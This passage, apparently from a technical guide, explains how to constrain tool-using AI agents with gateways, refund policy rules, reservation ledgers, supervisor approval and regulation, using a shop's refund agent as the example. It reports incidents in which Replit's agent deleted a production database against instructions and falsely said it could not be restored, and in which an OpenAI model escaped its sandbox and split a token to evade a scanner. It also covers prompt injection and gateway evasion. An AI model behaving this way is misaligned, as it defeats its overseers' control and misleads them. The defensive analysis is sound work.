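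Breaches of confidentiality are even harder to find in a database, because they occur in the agent's reply, and giving away a phone number changes nothing in the records. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on sales and service work and gives some of them explicit confidentiality rules. They must refuse to reveal other customers' personal details, internal operating data such as handling times, or non-public company knowledge such as the criteria for judging sales leads. The rule about personal details also depends on who is asking. The agent may give a delivery address to the customer who lives there, so it can follow the rule only if something other than the customer's own word has established who she is.

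### Two agents that broke a standing instruction

Tests with simulated customers do not establish how agents behave in real work. In two incidents, agents did things their instructions prohibited, although the two agents had access to different things.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. AI Incident Database's *Replit* adds that he had repeated the instruction and that a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes, was in force. The agent reportedly deleted the live database anyway and produced fake data and test results. It then falsely told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database.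 In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked.

Much of this account comes from Lemkin. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main point, that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the live application uses (Fortune, 2025).

Nobody has established why. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its earlier output, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. It is clearer that an agent doing development work could reach the production database, and that a written instruction was apparently the only safeguard. Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases and adding a mode in which the agent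 can only plan.

The second case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company was testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox should have blocked it from reaching GitHub, but after about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission.

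| | Replit's agent | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It could write to the production database | The sandbox should have blocked GitHub, but the model got around it |
| Standing instruction | Make no changes without permission | Post results only to Slack |
| Competing instruction | None reported | The contest's request to submit on GitHub |
| Known cause | Not established | The model followed the contest's instructions instead of its own |
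| Outcome | Lemkin recovered the data | OpenAI closed the submission, but others had already copied the method |

OpenAI's case therefore resembles the forwarded document in the refund example, not an agent misusing access it had been given. In both, text that the agent comes across while working competes with the instructions of the people it works for. The contest's instructions were ordinary directions for participants, and nobody had planted them to deceive the model.

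OpenAI writes that earlier models gave up on the GitHub step because they were less persistent and didn't find a way out of the sandbox. This suggests that they had also set out to break the instruction. If so, the new model made the same error of judgement as the earlier ones but was able to act on it.

The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. It doesn't name forgetting as the cause of the GitHub submission, and forgetting can't explain another case in the same post. A security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later, writing openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

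In both main cases the agent had been given the rule. These incidents count against the owner's proposal, which relies on models acting on the rules they receive. But with only two incidents and no count of the times agents obeyed such instructions, we can't tell how often agents disobey them.

### What a better model can add

The owner's proposal still looks much better than it would have two years ago. Models now choose correctly when a request clearly calls for one tool, and the best ones follow a policy of moderate length in nearly every telecom task. Scores on the banking test have roughly doubled within a year. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at keeping track of the original request and earlier constraints when a user adds new instructions, which the company had documented as a weakness.

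How much further improvement can help depends on why a refund goes wrong:

| Why the agent pays a wrong refund | Could a better model prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The rule and the open dispute are both in its context, and it pays anyway | Yes |
| The customer claims that the dispute is over, and the agent doesn't look it up | Yes |
| The shop records store credit in a spreadsheet that no tool can read | Only by noticing the gap and asking |
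| The manager has told her staff about a rule but never written it down | Only by asking, and only if something prompts the question |
| Another copy of the agent pays the same customer a moment after the lookup | No, if nothing tells either copy about the other |

The first two rows probably cover many of the failures in the tests above, where the agents mostly had the facts or could have fetched them. If models keep improving, these failures will probably become less common.

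Even a low error rate may be too high when customers can choose how often to try. Suppose the agent gives a persistent customer an undeserved refund in 2% of conversations. If conversations were independent, a customer who started 20 would have a 33% chance of getting at least one such refund (1 − 0.98²⁰). The banking results suggest that errors cluster instead. Most attempts would then fail, but a customer who found a story that worked could reuse it and tell others.

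The lower rows of the table concern facts that never reach the model. The tests reveal little about these because every task has to be solvable. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), agents build customer-service agents for a client, and every fact about the client's policy is in at least one document or known to the simulated client, who can supply it if asked. The paper acknowledges that real companies offer no such guarantee and that their requirements may go unrecorded or contradict each other. It describes noticing such problems as part of the job, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

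A very good model might notice some of them. If the shop's instructions mention a $500 limit but don't specify whether store credit counts towards it, the agent could ask before paying the $180. It is much less likely to ask about a rule if nothing it reads hints at it. Suppose the manager decided this morning to replace all lamps from a faulty batch instead of refunding them, and told two colleagues in person. The agent would find an undisputed order, a customer below every limit and a written policy that allows the refund, so it would see no reason to ask.

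## Rules and approvals applied at the moment of the call

Software can apply the manager's rules only once they are written down. The shop then doesn't have to rely on the model to follow them. It can send every tool call through a gateway, an intermediary that checks calls before passing them on. There, a policy engine applies the shop's rules to the facts and allows, refuses or holds the call, so the model can still propose a refund but no longer decides whether it goes out.

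### One refund through the gateway

The shop is the natural operator of this gateway because it holds most of the facts. To the agent's client, the gateway looks like an MCP server. To the payment company's server, it looks like a client. If the agent asks to refund $180 on order 8812, the gateway could handle the call like this:

1. It checks the access token and establishes that the caller is the shop's customer-service agent. The token's scopes show only that this agent may issue refunds at all.
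2. It looks for the server and the tool on a closed list, which names every tool the agent may use and excludes all others. The payment company's `issue_refund` is on the list. The gift-card company's tool of the same name would need its own entry.
3. It validates the arguments against the definition that the shop's reviewer approved. It also makes checks that the schema lacks, such as whether the amount is positive and whether the order belongs to the customer in this conversation.
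4. It fetches the current facts: the dispute status from the payment company, earlier refunds and store credit from the shop's records, and the source of the request from the host.
5. The policy engine applies the shop's refund rule to those facts.
6. The gateway forwards the call, refuses it or holds it until someone decides.
7. It logs the decision and the facts behind it, and adds the result when the payment company replies.

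The first two steps and most of the third need only the call and the gateway's own settings, so they are quick. Checking whose order it is and fetching the facts in step 4 take longer, because the gateway has to query other systems.

A list of allowed tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the payment company adds a tool called `issue_payout` next week, an agent restricted to allowed tools can't use it until someone at the shop adds it to the list. With a list of forbidden tools, the agent could use it until someone noticed.

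### The refund policy as a rule

The shop's policy fits in a few lines that the manager can read and correct:

```text
Use the first line that applies.

1. REFUSE                 if a card dispute is open on the order
2. HOLD for a supervisor  if any fact in this rule is missing
                          or more than a minute old
3. HOLD for the customer  if she has not asked for this refund
4. HOLD for a supervisor  if the amount is over $200
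5. HOLD for a supervisor  if refunded_30_days + amount is over $500
6. ALLOW
```

This rule gives the right result in all four earlier situations where the agent could send the same $180 call. The refund is paid to the customer with no earlier refunds (line 6), held when it would bring the total to $530 (line 5) and refused for the disputed order (line 1). When the request is in the forwarded document, the customer is asked about it (line 3).

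A supervisor's approval overrides only lines 4 and 5. When she approves, the gateway fetches the facts again and restarts from line 1, so a dispute that opened while the refund was waiting still stops it.

Ordinary software can apply every line except perhaps the third, which requires interpreting the customer's messages to tell whether she has asked for a refund. A host can separate what she typed from what she attached, which would catch the forwarded document. But if she typed "can you sort this out?", a language model or a person would have to decide what she meant.

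For the refund that line 5 holds, the gateway might log this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-05T14:02:11Z",
  "caller": "support-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "customer C-301",
  "server": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "8812", "amount": 180 },
  "facts": { "refunded_30_days": 350, "dispute_open": false },
  "decision": "hold",
  "reason": "refund rule version 7, line 5",
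  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736"
}
```

The `facts` entry lets an investigator distinguish a bad rule from a good rule that received the wrong number. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) recommends recording the whole chain of people and programs behind a call, the decision and its basis, and a trace identifier that links records from different systems. Model Context Protocol now documents where to put that identifier in a request's `_meta` field. Nwodo and Garg also point out that the gateway has to log its own refusals, because a refused call never reaches the tool that would otherwise record it.

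### Two refunds at the same moment

The rule doesn't yet prevent the problem of overlapping refunds described earlier, in which one payment changes the total used to approve another. Suppose a customer who has received $300 in the past 30 days asks for two $180 refunds at the same time, one by email and one by chat:

| Step | Email refund | Chat refund | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway reads $300 | | $300 |
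| 2 | | Gateway reads $300 | $300 |
| 3 | $300 + $180 = $480, allowed | | $300 |
| 4 | | $300 + $180 = $480, allowed | $300 |
| 5 | Payment company pays $180 | | $480 |
| 6 | | Payment company pays $180 | $660 |

Each check is correct given the data it used, but the customer still receives $160 more than the limit. Fresher data wouldn't prevent this, because both readings were accurate when the gateway made them.

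The excess grows with the number of simultaneous calls. If the limit is *L*, the customer has already received *P*, and *n* simultaneous calls each request the remaining amount, the total can reach *P* + *n*(*L* − *P*). Ten simultaneous refunds of $200 would bring this customer's total to $2,300. She could cause this deliberately by sending ten messages at once.

The remedy is to reserve the amount before making the call. The gateway keeps a ledger for each customer with two figures: *P*, the refunds paid in the past 30 days, and *R*, the refunds it has allowed but not yet seen completed. For a new refund of *a* dollars, it does the following:

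1. In one indivisible database operation, it checks whether *P* + *R* + *a* is at most $500 and, if so, adds *a* to *R*.
2. It sends the call only if that reservation succeeded.
3. If the refund goes through, it moves *a* from *R* to *P*.
4. If the refund definitely failed, it subtracts *a* from *R*.
5. If no answer arrives, it leaves *a* in *R* until it learns what happened.

The email refund now brings the total to $480 ($300 + $0 + $180), so the gateway reserves $180 for it. The chat refund would then bring the total to $660 ($300 + $180 + $180), so the gateway holds it. The gateway has to check the total and reserve the money in one operation. Otherwise, both refunds could pass the check before the gateway reserved money for either.

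Programmers often let reservations expire in case a program crashes and never releases them. This is risky for refunds, which Google includes among the operations that can take 10 to 60 seconds. A reservation that expired after 30 seconds could free the allowance while the money was still on its way. It would be safer for the gateway to check the outcome with the payment company before freeing the allowance.

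The ledger protects the limit only if every refund goes through it, including store credit that staff issue by hand. It also can't stop other parties from changing facts they control. For example, a bank may open a dispute after the gateway has checked for one, so the payment company's server should check again as it pays.

### What MCP supplies for these controls

Before the July 2026 release, a gateway had to read the body of each request to find out which tool it was for. Clients must now copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers, the short labelled lines that precede the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) also lets a server's owner mark selected parameters for copying. If the payment company adds `"x-mcp-header": "Order"` to `order_id`, the refund call's headers include these:

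```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Param-Order: 8812
```

The company can't do the same with `amount`, because the refund tool declares it as a `number`, which allows decimals. Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values may go into headers. If the company marked the field anyway, clients that follow the specification would have to drop the whole tool from their lists. To send the amount in a header, the company would first need to change the field to a whole number of cents.

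Headers come from the client, so a hostile client could put `get_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. A server that follows the July specification must reject the mismatch, but a server built for an earlier version may not check. The specification therefore advises gateways that enforce policy through headers to refuse requests that declare an older version. Clients can also encode a tool's name in Base64, so the name no longer appears as plain text. A gateway that blocks `issue_refund` by searching for that exact text would miss the encoded name, but a gateway that permits only the names on a closed list would reject it.

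Model Context Protocol forbids gateways and servers from treating these headers as trusted input for security decisions. Nwodo and Garg treat them as a coarse filter and recommend investigating any mismatch as a security event. The shop's gateway must read the body to get the amount anyway, so the headers mainly help it reject calls to unlisted tools early.

MCP also gives a server a way to pause a call and ask a question. Instead of a result, it can return something like this:

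```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_refund": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "message": "Did you ask for a $180 refund on order 8812?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJvcmRlciI6Ijg4MTIi..."
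}
```

Google's announcement of the release spells the first value `inputRequired`, so a programmer who copies that example may find that it doesn't work.

In Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the client then collects the answer and resends the original call under a new request ID, with the answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`. That field holds whatever the server needs to resume, so the server doesn't have to store anything in the meantime.

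Since `requestState` passes through the client, the server must assume that someone may have altered it. If it affects permissions or business rules, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check. The server should also tie it to the caller, give it a short lifetime and include a digest of the original arguments. Without the digest, a client could attach the customer's confirmation of $180 to a call for $1,800.

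These measures don't stop a client from sending the same confirmed call twice, so the server has to keep its own record of used confirmations. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that protection against repeated calls "is not directly enforced by MCP". The gateway can't prevent repeated calls by adding its own idempotency key, because the refund tool rejects any field the payment company hasn't defined.

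The question also has to reach the right person. It goes to whoever is using the client, which in the shop's case may be the customer. She can confirm that she requested the refund, but she would also approve one over the $500 limit, so the gateway needs a separate channel to the supervisor for that decision, such as a queue in the staff software. Meanwhile, the gateway could use MCP's Tasks extension, which lets a server return an identifier immediately and the result later. The agent could then tell the customer that someone is reviewing her refund.

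Some clients can't show questions, and a server must not send one to a client that hasn't declared support for them. With these clients, the gateway has to refuse the call or hold it for staff.

MCP's specification pages on tools and HTTP define no standard field for a call's purpose or for an approval the caller has obtained. If a server responds to a call with a question, the caller repeats the call with the answer included, but nothing in that exchange proves who gave the answer. If a supervisor approves a $300 refund in the shop's staff software, the payment company receives the same call as if nobody had approved it.

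The shop can put an approval number in `_meta`, but the payment company would have to agree on what the number means and how to verify it. A purpose field filled in by the agent would be of limited use, because an agent that had mistaken a forwarded document for a request would still write "customer requested refund".

### Attested admission and SMCP

Two research designs from 2026 would add some of what MCP lacks. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) focuses on which servers and tools an agent may reach. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving it access to every tool on them, such as one that might delete a whole mailbox.

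In the general design, a server publishes a signed statement of its identity and of how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before using the server, the host checks the signature against a fixed set of keys that its operator trusts. It lets the agent call only the tools on that server's closed list and repeats both checks before every call. It records each decision in a log in which each entry depends cryptographically on the previous one, so an auditor can detect a deleted entry.

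Enclawed implements this and ships in two versions. The stricter version refuses a server that fails the check, while the open version warns and lets the host continue. The closed tool list applies in both.

All 48 of the company's automated tests pass. In a separate campaign, a small language model generated 27,025 tool names intended to get past the list, and the software blocked every one before anything went over the network. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the software accepts only exact matches and the campaign mostly repeated the same text comparison. The company's own attack tests were more informative, because they revealed that an earlier version failed to tie a signed statement to the server it was for.

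The company also tested the software live with Gmail's server, where it passed on a call to a listed tool and blocked a call to an unlisted one. But Google doesn't publish a signed statement of this kind, so the test used Enclawed's own signed connector instead. The test is therefore better evidence for the closed list than for the new statement. Separate sensitivity levels for individual tools, a way to revoke a signing key quickly and adoption by MCP are still proposals.

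Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, attach more information to the call itself. Every user, agent and server first registers and receives a 32-character identity code. Each call then carries a "security context" that includes:

- the calling agent and the chain of people and agents it acts for
- identifiers for the session and the user's task
- a risk level and the sensitivity of the data
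- a reference to the policy that applies

A policy engine reads this context, then permits the call, denies it, or permits it with conditions, such as hiding personal details in the result. For example, a policy could allow a sensitive operation only if the risk is below medium and the chain includes a verified person.

This would let the payment company distinguish a refund the manager had delegated from one the agent started on its own. But the listed fields include neither the customer's refund total nor the dispute, so the policy engine would still have to look those up. The fields include an identifier for the task but not its purpose. Because the agent assembles the request, including its risk level, something more reliable would have to set or check that level.

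Hou and colleagues report no implementation or experiment, and they list reference implementations as future work. They show example messages for a sales-data query and a table that matches known attacks to parts of the design. Their conclusion that SMCP can effectively reduce the most pressing threats is therefore based only on the design.

| | Metere | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Built | Server check, closed tool list and log | Nothing reported |
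| Tested | Automated tests, generated attacks and a live test with Gmail | Worked examples only |
| Only proposed | Levels for single tools, key revocation, adoption by MCP | The whole design |
| Effect on the $180 refund | Passes in all four situations if `issue_refund` is on the list | Depends on the rule and facts in the policy engine |

Metere's software could handle the closed list and the log in the shop's gateway. The shop would still have to write the refund rule, keep the ledger and connect both to its records.

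### What a supervisor can add

When the rule holds a refund, a supervisor has to decide whether to approve it based on what the software shows her. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show people a tool's inputs before calling it. Here the inputs are order 8812 and $180, and she can't tell from these alone whether the refund is right.

The earlier experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that giving reviewers more information can help. Reviewers approved 55% of rule-breaking proposals when they saw only a short description, and still approved 32.5% when they also had the exact arguments, the rules and a log of earlier steps.

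For the refund that would bring the total to $530, a useful approval screen might contain:

| What the supervisor sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Refund $180 on order 8812 | The call |
| Held because the total would reach $530 and the limit is $500 | The policy engine |
| Earlier refunds of $250 to her card and $100 in store credit | The shop's ledger |
| No open dispute at 14:02 | The payment company |
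| The customer's request in her own words | The host |

I would leave the agent's summary off the approval screen, or at least label it clearly. If a customer has talked the agent into an undeserved refund, the summary may present her story to the supervisor as fact.

Supervisors may also start approving by habit, which an approval rate alone can't reveal. Suppose the shop sends all of its 400 daily refunds to a supervisor, and eight of them are wrong. If she approves them all without reading them, she is still right 98% of the time, and her approval rate is only two percentage points higher than that of a careful supervisor who rejects just those eight.

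The shop could measure the difference by adding a few test refunds that it knows are wrong and that can't pay out, then counting how many she approves. The experiment's 32.5% can't replace that measurement because it comes from other reviewers judging other cases.

Asking less often leaves her more time for each decision. At one minute each, 400 refunds would take six hours and 40 minutes. A review is worth its cost when:

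*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the refund is wrong, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss she would prevent and *c* is the cost of her time. The earlier example assumed a $3 check and one wrong $180 refund in 100. If the supervisor catches 67.5% of errors, as those reviewers did, each review prevents an average loss of about $1.22, which is less than the review costs. If one in ten refunds above the $500 limit is wrong, each review of those refunds prevents an average loss of about $12.15.

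By the same calculation, review is worthwhile for rare calls that could do great damage. If deleting the customer database would cost the shop $1 million, a review is worth $67.50 even when only one such call in 10,000 is a mistake. But the shop doesn't need a person to refuse a refund on a disputed order, because the rule already settles it. The law may require oversight beyond what this calculation justifies.

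An approval should cover one exact call. If the supervisor approves $180 on order 8812, the gateway should reject a call with a different amount or order, a second call that uses the same approval, and a call that arrives after the approval expires. Most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined had no approval step by default, so the shop should enforce these conditions in its gateway instead of relying on the host.

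### What these controls cost

The written rule is still incomplete. Line 4 holds a $300 refund, but the agent could split it into two of $150. The shop can close this gap by applying the $200 limit to all refunds on an order, but only after someone thinks of it. The gateway would also refund a lamp from the faulty batch, because nobody has added the manager's decision to the rule.

Facts also go out of date. Line 2 accepts facts up to a minute old, so it could miss a dispute that opened 20 seconds ago. A shorter limit would catch more disputes but require more lookups, which take time.

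Nwodo and Garg argue that a permission check must be able to run thousands of times per task, taking single-digit milliseconds each time, or teams will bypass it and give their agents one broad credential. They offer no measurements, but the concern is reasonable, since an agent may make dozens of calls where a person would click once. Checking a closed list should be fast enough. Querying the payment company over the internet probably won't be, so the shop should do that only for calls that move money. An agent that looks up 30 orders and issues one refund would then wait for the payment company only once.

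The gateway can also break down. For refunds, the safer choice is to stop issuing them until it works again, because otherwise no limits would apply during an outage. The shop might still let the agent look up orders in the meantime so that customers can track their parcels.

Someone also has to maintain the list, the rule and the connections to the shop's records. Nwodo and Garg describe an illustrative company with about 50 MCP server endpoints, including roughly seven for a single product. The connection list doesn't reliably show which endpoints are for testing and which are live, so an administrator who picked the wrong entry could give a test agent access to real payments. The shop can turn the four refund situations and the pair of simultaneous refunds into automated tests, and run them whenever someone edits the rule.

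Finally, the gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. The agent could get around it in several ways:

- It has its own key for the payment company's API.
- It uses a server on its own machine that connects directly to the payment company.
- It has a browser tool and can log in to the payment company's website.

The best protection is to give only the gateway the payment credentials, so that a refund request by any other route fails. The shop can also block the agent's network access to the payment company. That block needs monitoring, as OpenAI learned when its internal model found a way out of its sandbox. A simple daily check is to compare the payment company's records with the gateway's log. Any refund missing from the log bypassed the gateway.

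## What the tool provider and the deploying organisation each answer for

Nothing in MCP requires the shop to run a gateway, keep a refund ledger or employ a supervisor. The specification assigns duties to pieces of software, while laws and official guidance assign them to organisations. For the four questions about a call, the combined result is roughly this:

| Question | Who is expected to answer | What MCP requires |
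|---|---|---|
| Does the tool exist, and how does a client call it? | The tool provider | The server must return the tools available to this client, with valid input schemas |
| Is its description true? | The provider writes it, and the host decides whether to believe it | Clients must distrust annotations from untrusted servers |
| May this caller use it? | The provider | The server must have access controls |
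| Should the caller use it in this case? | The deployer, through its host | Nothing firm, though a person should be able to refuse the call |

### Duties under the MCP specification

Model Context Protocol sets its firmest rules for servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool and remove harmful content from outputs. Its rules for clients are mostly recommendations. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before a call, check results before the model reads them, set time limits and keep a log, but they can conform to the protocol without doing any of these things.

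The host has the broadest responsibilities, and they are specified in the least detail. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements and for handling the user's authorization decisions, but doesn't specify what those policies should contain.

This division is deliberate. One of MCP's design principles is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", so hosts handle the complex work of coordination. Another is that a server shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, which is why the payment server never receives the customer's messages.

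The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol also contained general principles, including that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations. However, this "must" was lowercase, and in specifications of this kind only the capitalised word creates a formal requirement.

The architecture has no separate role for the deployer. If the shop writes its own host, it controls everything the host does. If it rents a ready-made support agent, the vendor decides whether to include an approval screen, and the shop can at most decide whether to switch it on. Each can then assume the other is handling the fourth question.

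### Why conformance doesn't make a deployment safe

Suppose the payment company's server validates every input, checks that each order belongs to the caller, sanitizes its results and accepts at most ten refunds a minute. The shop's client treats annotations as untrusted where it should, but it doesn't ask anyone to approve calls and keeps no log. Both follow the rules above, yet the agent could issue 4,800 refunds in an eight-hour night, and the shop would have no record of its own to explain them.

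In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency similarly concluded that MCP's security in real deployments depends heavily on how carefully people implement it. The agency quotes the project's own statement that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

In two of its examples, the tools worked much as their owners had built them to, and the danger came from combining them. In the first, users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to their repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. In the second, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing the user's messages.

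A deployment can also become unsafe when its purpose changes, even though its messages may all remain valid. In an example from the NSA, a developer installs a simple weather server without restrictions, and someone later adapts it to process sensitive information about the people at a location.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers defects in the specification and the official libraries, such as ways to bypass authorization or reach another customer's data. It excludes some dangerous arrangements, including a host starting a server as a program on the same machine. The library doesn't protect either from the other, and the policy doesn't count this as a security flaw because the user has already let the server run code by starting it. A deployer that wants to isolate such a server has to do so itself.

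The agency published its advice in May 2026, two months before MCP removed sessions, so some of its criticism is out of date. Akamai, a security vendor, says the July release eliminated session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that attackers could exploit new features if developers don't secure them. One such feature is long-running tasks. SecurityWeek describes how an attacker could start a resource-intensive operation with one request and then disconnect, leaving the server to do the work. It sees the growing risk in the servers people build on the new specification, not in the protocol itself.

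Conformance is still useful because a client and server that both follow the July rules will agree on what a message means, and a token meant for another server won't work. But the same conforming server can be low-risk on a developer's laptop and dangerous as a shared service for a thousand companies. A security paper that the AI Alliance summarises likewise calls MCP security highly dependent on the deployment.

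The organisation that adopts MCP would have to carry out almost all the additions that NSA recommends. NSA says the organisation should audit server code, restrict outgoing connections, log each call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, keep an inventory of its servers, and scan its network for unapproved ones.

### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research into how agents prove their identity. None of this work places a legal duty on the shop.

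*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes work on applying existing identity standards to agents. In presenting the paper, NIST (2026) names the risks of giving agents access to varied data, tools and applications, and calls for suitable identification and authorization controls, but sets no limit on what an agent may do with a tool once it has access.

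The project is still at an early stage. Its current NIST page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the paper used "AI" instead of "SI"), lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has released a summary of the comments so far and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis. In a post based on those comments, NIST observes that many of the weak practices around agents have troubled identity management for decades.

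Voluntary guidance can still affect a company's obligations. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what buyers require of suppliers. If the shop sold to a government department, for example, the contract could require it to follow a NIST recommendation.

### What Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies ask for

Singapore addresses deployers more directly. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from its digital ministry, MDDI, presents the framework as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. The framework applies to all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework* reports that it covers both in-house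 and third-party systems, so organisations that buy their agents are included. But it is a best-practice guide, as CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it, and not a law.

The framework's first recommendation is to assess the risks in advance, which includes choosing suitable uses and "placing limits on agents' powers", in the wording of FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). For the shop, this would mean deciding whether its agent should have a refund tool before deciding how to supervise it. The other three recommendations are to make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly.

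Cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued joint guidance in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks, and strictly control what they can access. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds that organisations should check third-party tools before deployment and keep human approval for high-impact actions.

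Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes this guidance's call for "developers, vendors and operators" to build layered defences. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle which of the three should act when a particular safeguard is missing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but readers who know MCP may misread its terms. In the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, so the payment company doesn't become one merely by offering a refund tool. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, as the shop does.

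The Act's detailed duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI that companies use to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Ordinary shop refunds aren't on the list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent. They could apply to a system that used the same language model to rank the shop's job applicants.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

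- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how the system operates
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as the supervisor who approves all 400 refunds does. Neither article specifies which tools an agent may call or restricts what it may do with them.

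Article 25 comes closer to describing the relationship between the shop and the payment company. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. This is the only provision discussed here that legally requires some tool suppliers to help the company building on their work.

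The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law moved the duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028.

| | Binding? | Whom it covers | Tool access or limits on actions |
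|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's work on agents | No | Standards bodies, researchers and organisations that use agents | Names access to tools as a risk, but sets no limits |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought | Advises limits on agents' powers |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Developers, vendors and operators | Advises strict access controls, checks on third-party tools and approval of high-impact actions |
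| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and some of their suppliers | Requires human oversight and a way to stop the system, but has no rule on which tools it may use |

In late 2026, none of these four sources legally requires the shop to restrict its refund tool, but that doesn't free the shop from the consequences if the agent gets a refund wrong.

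### When an organisation is bound by its automated system

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia decided a dispute similar to the shop's problem. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's written policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, travelled and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused to pay.

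Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that claim because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

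The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also concerns something a chatbot wrote, while an agent with tools can move money. Its reasoning still helps with three kinds of mistaken refund.

Suppose the shop's agent promises a customer $180 that the shop's rules don't allow, and she buys a replacement lamp relying on that promise. On the tribunal's reasoning, the shop couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the model. Its private $500 limit wouldn't help much either, because she had no way to know about it. A customer who had lied to the agent about a card dispute would have a much weaker claim, since she could hardly say she had reasonably relied on the answer.

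Second, suppose the agent actually pays $180 that nobody owes. The payment company received a valid call with the shop's own token, so it has good grounds to treat the refund as the shop's instruction. *Moffatt* doesn't decide whether the shop can recover the money from the customer. Many legal systems let people reclaim money paid by mistake, but with exceptions, such as when the recipient has spent it in good faith.

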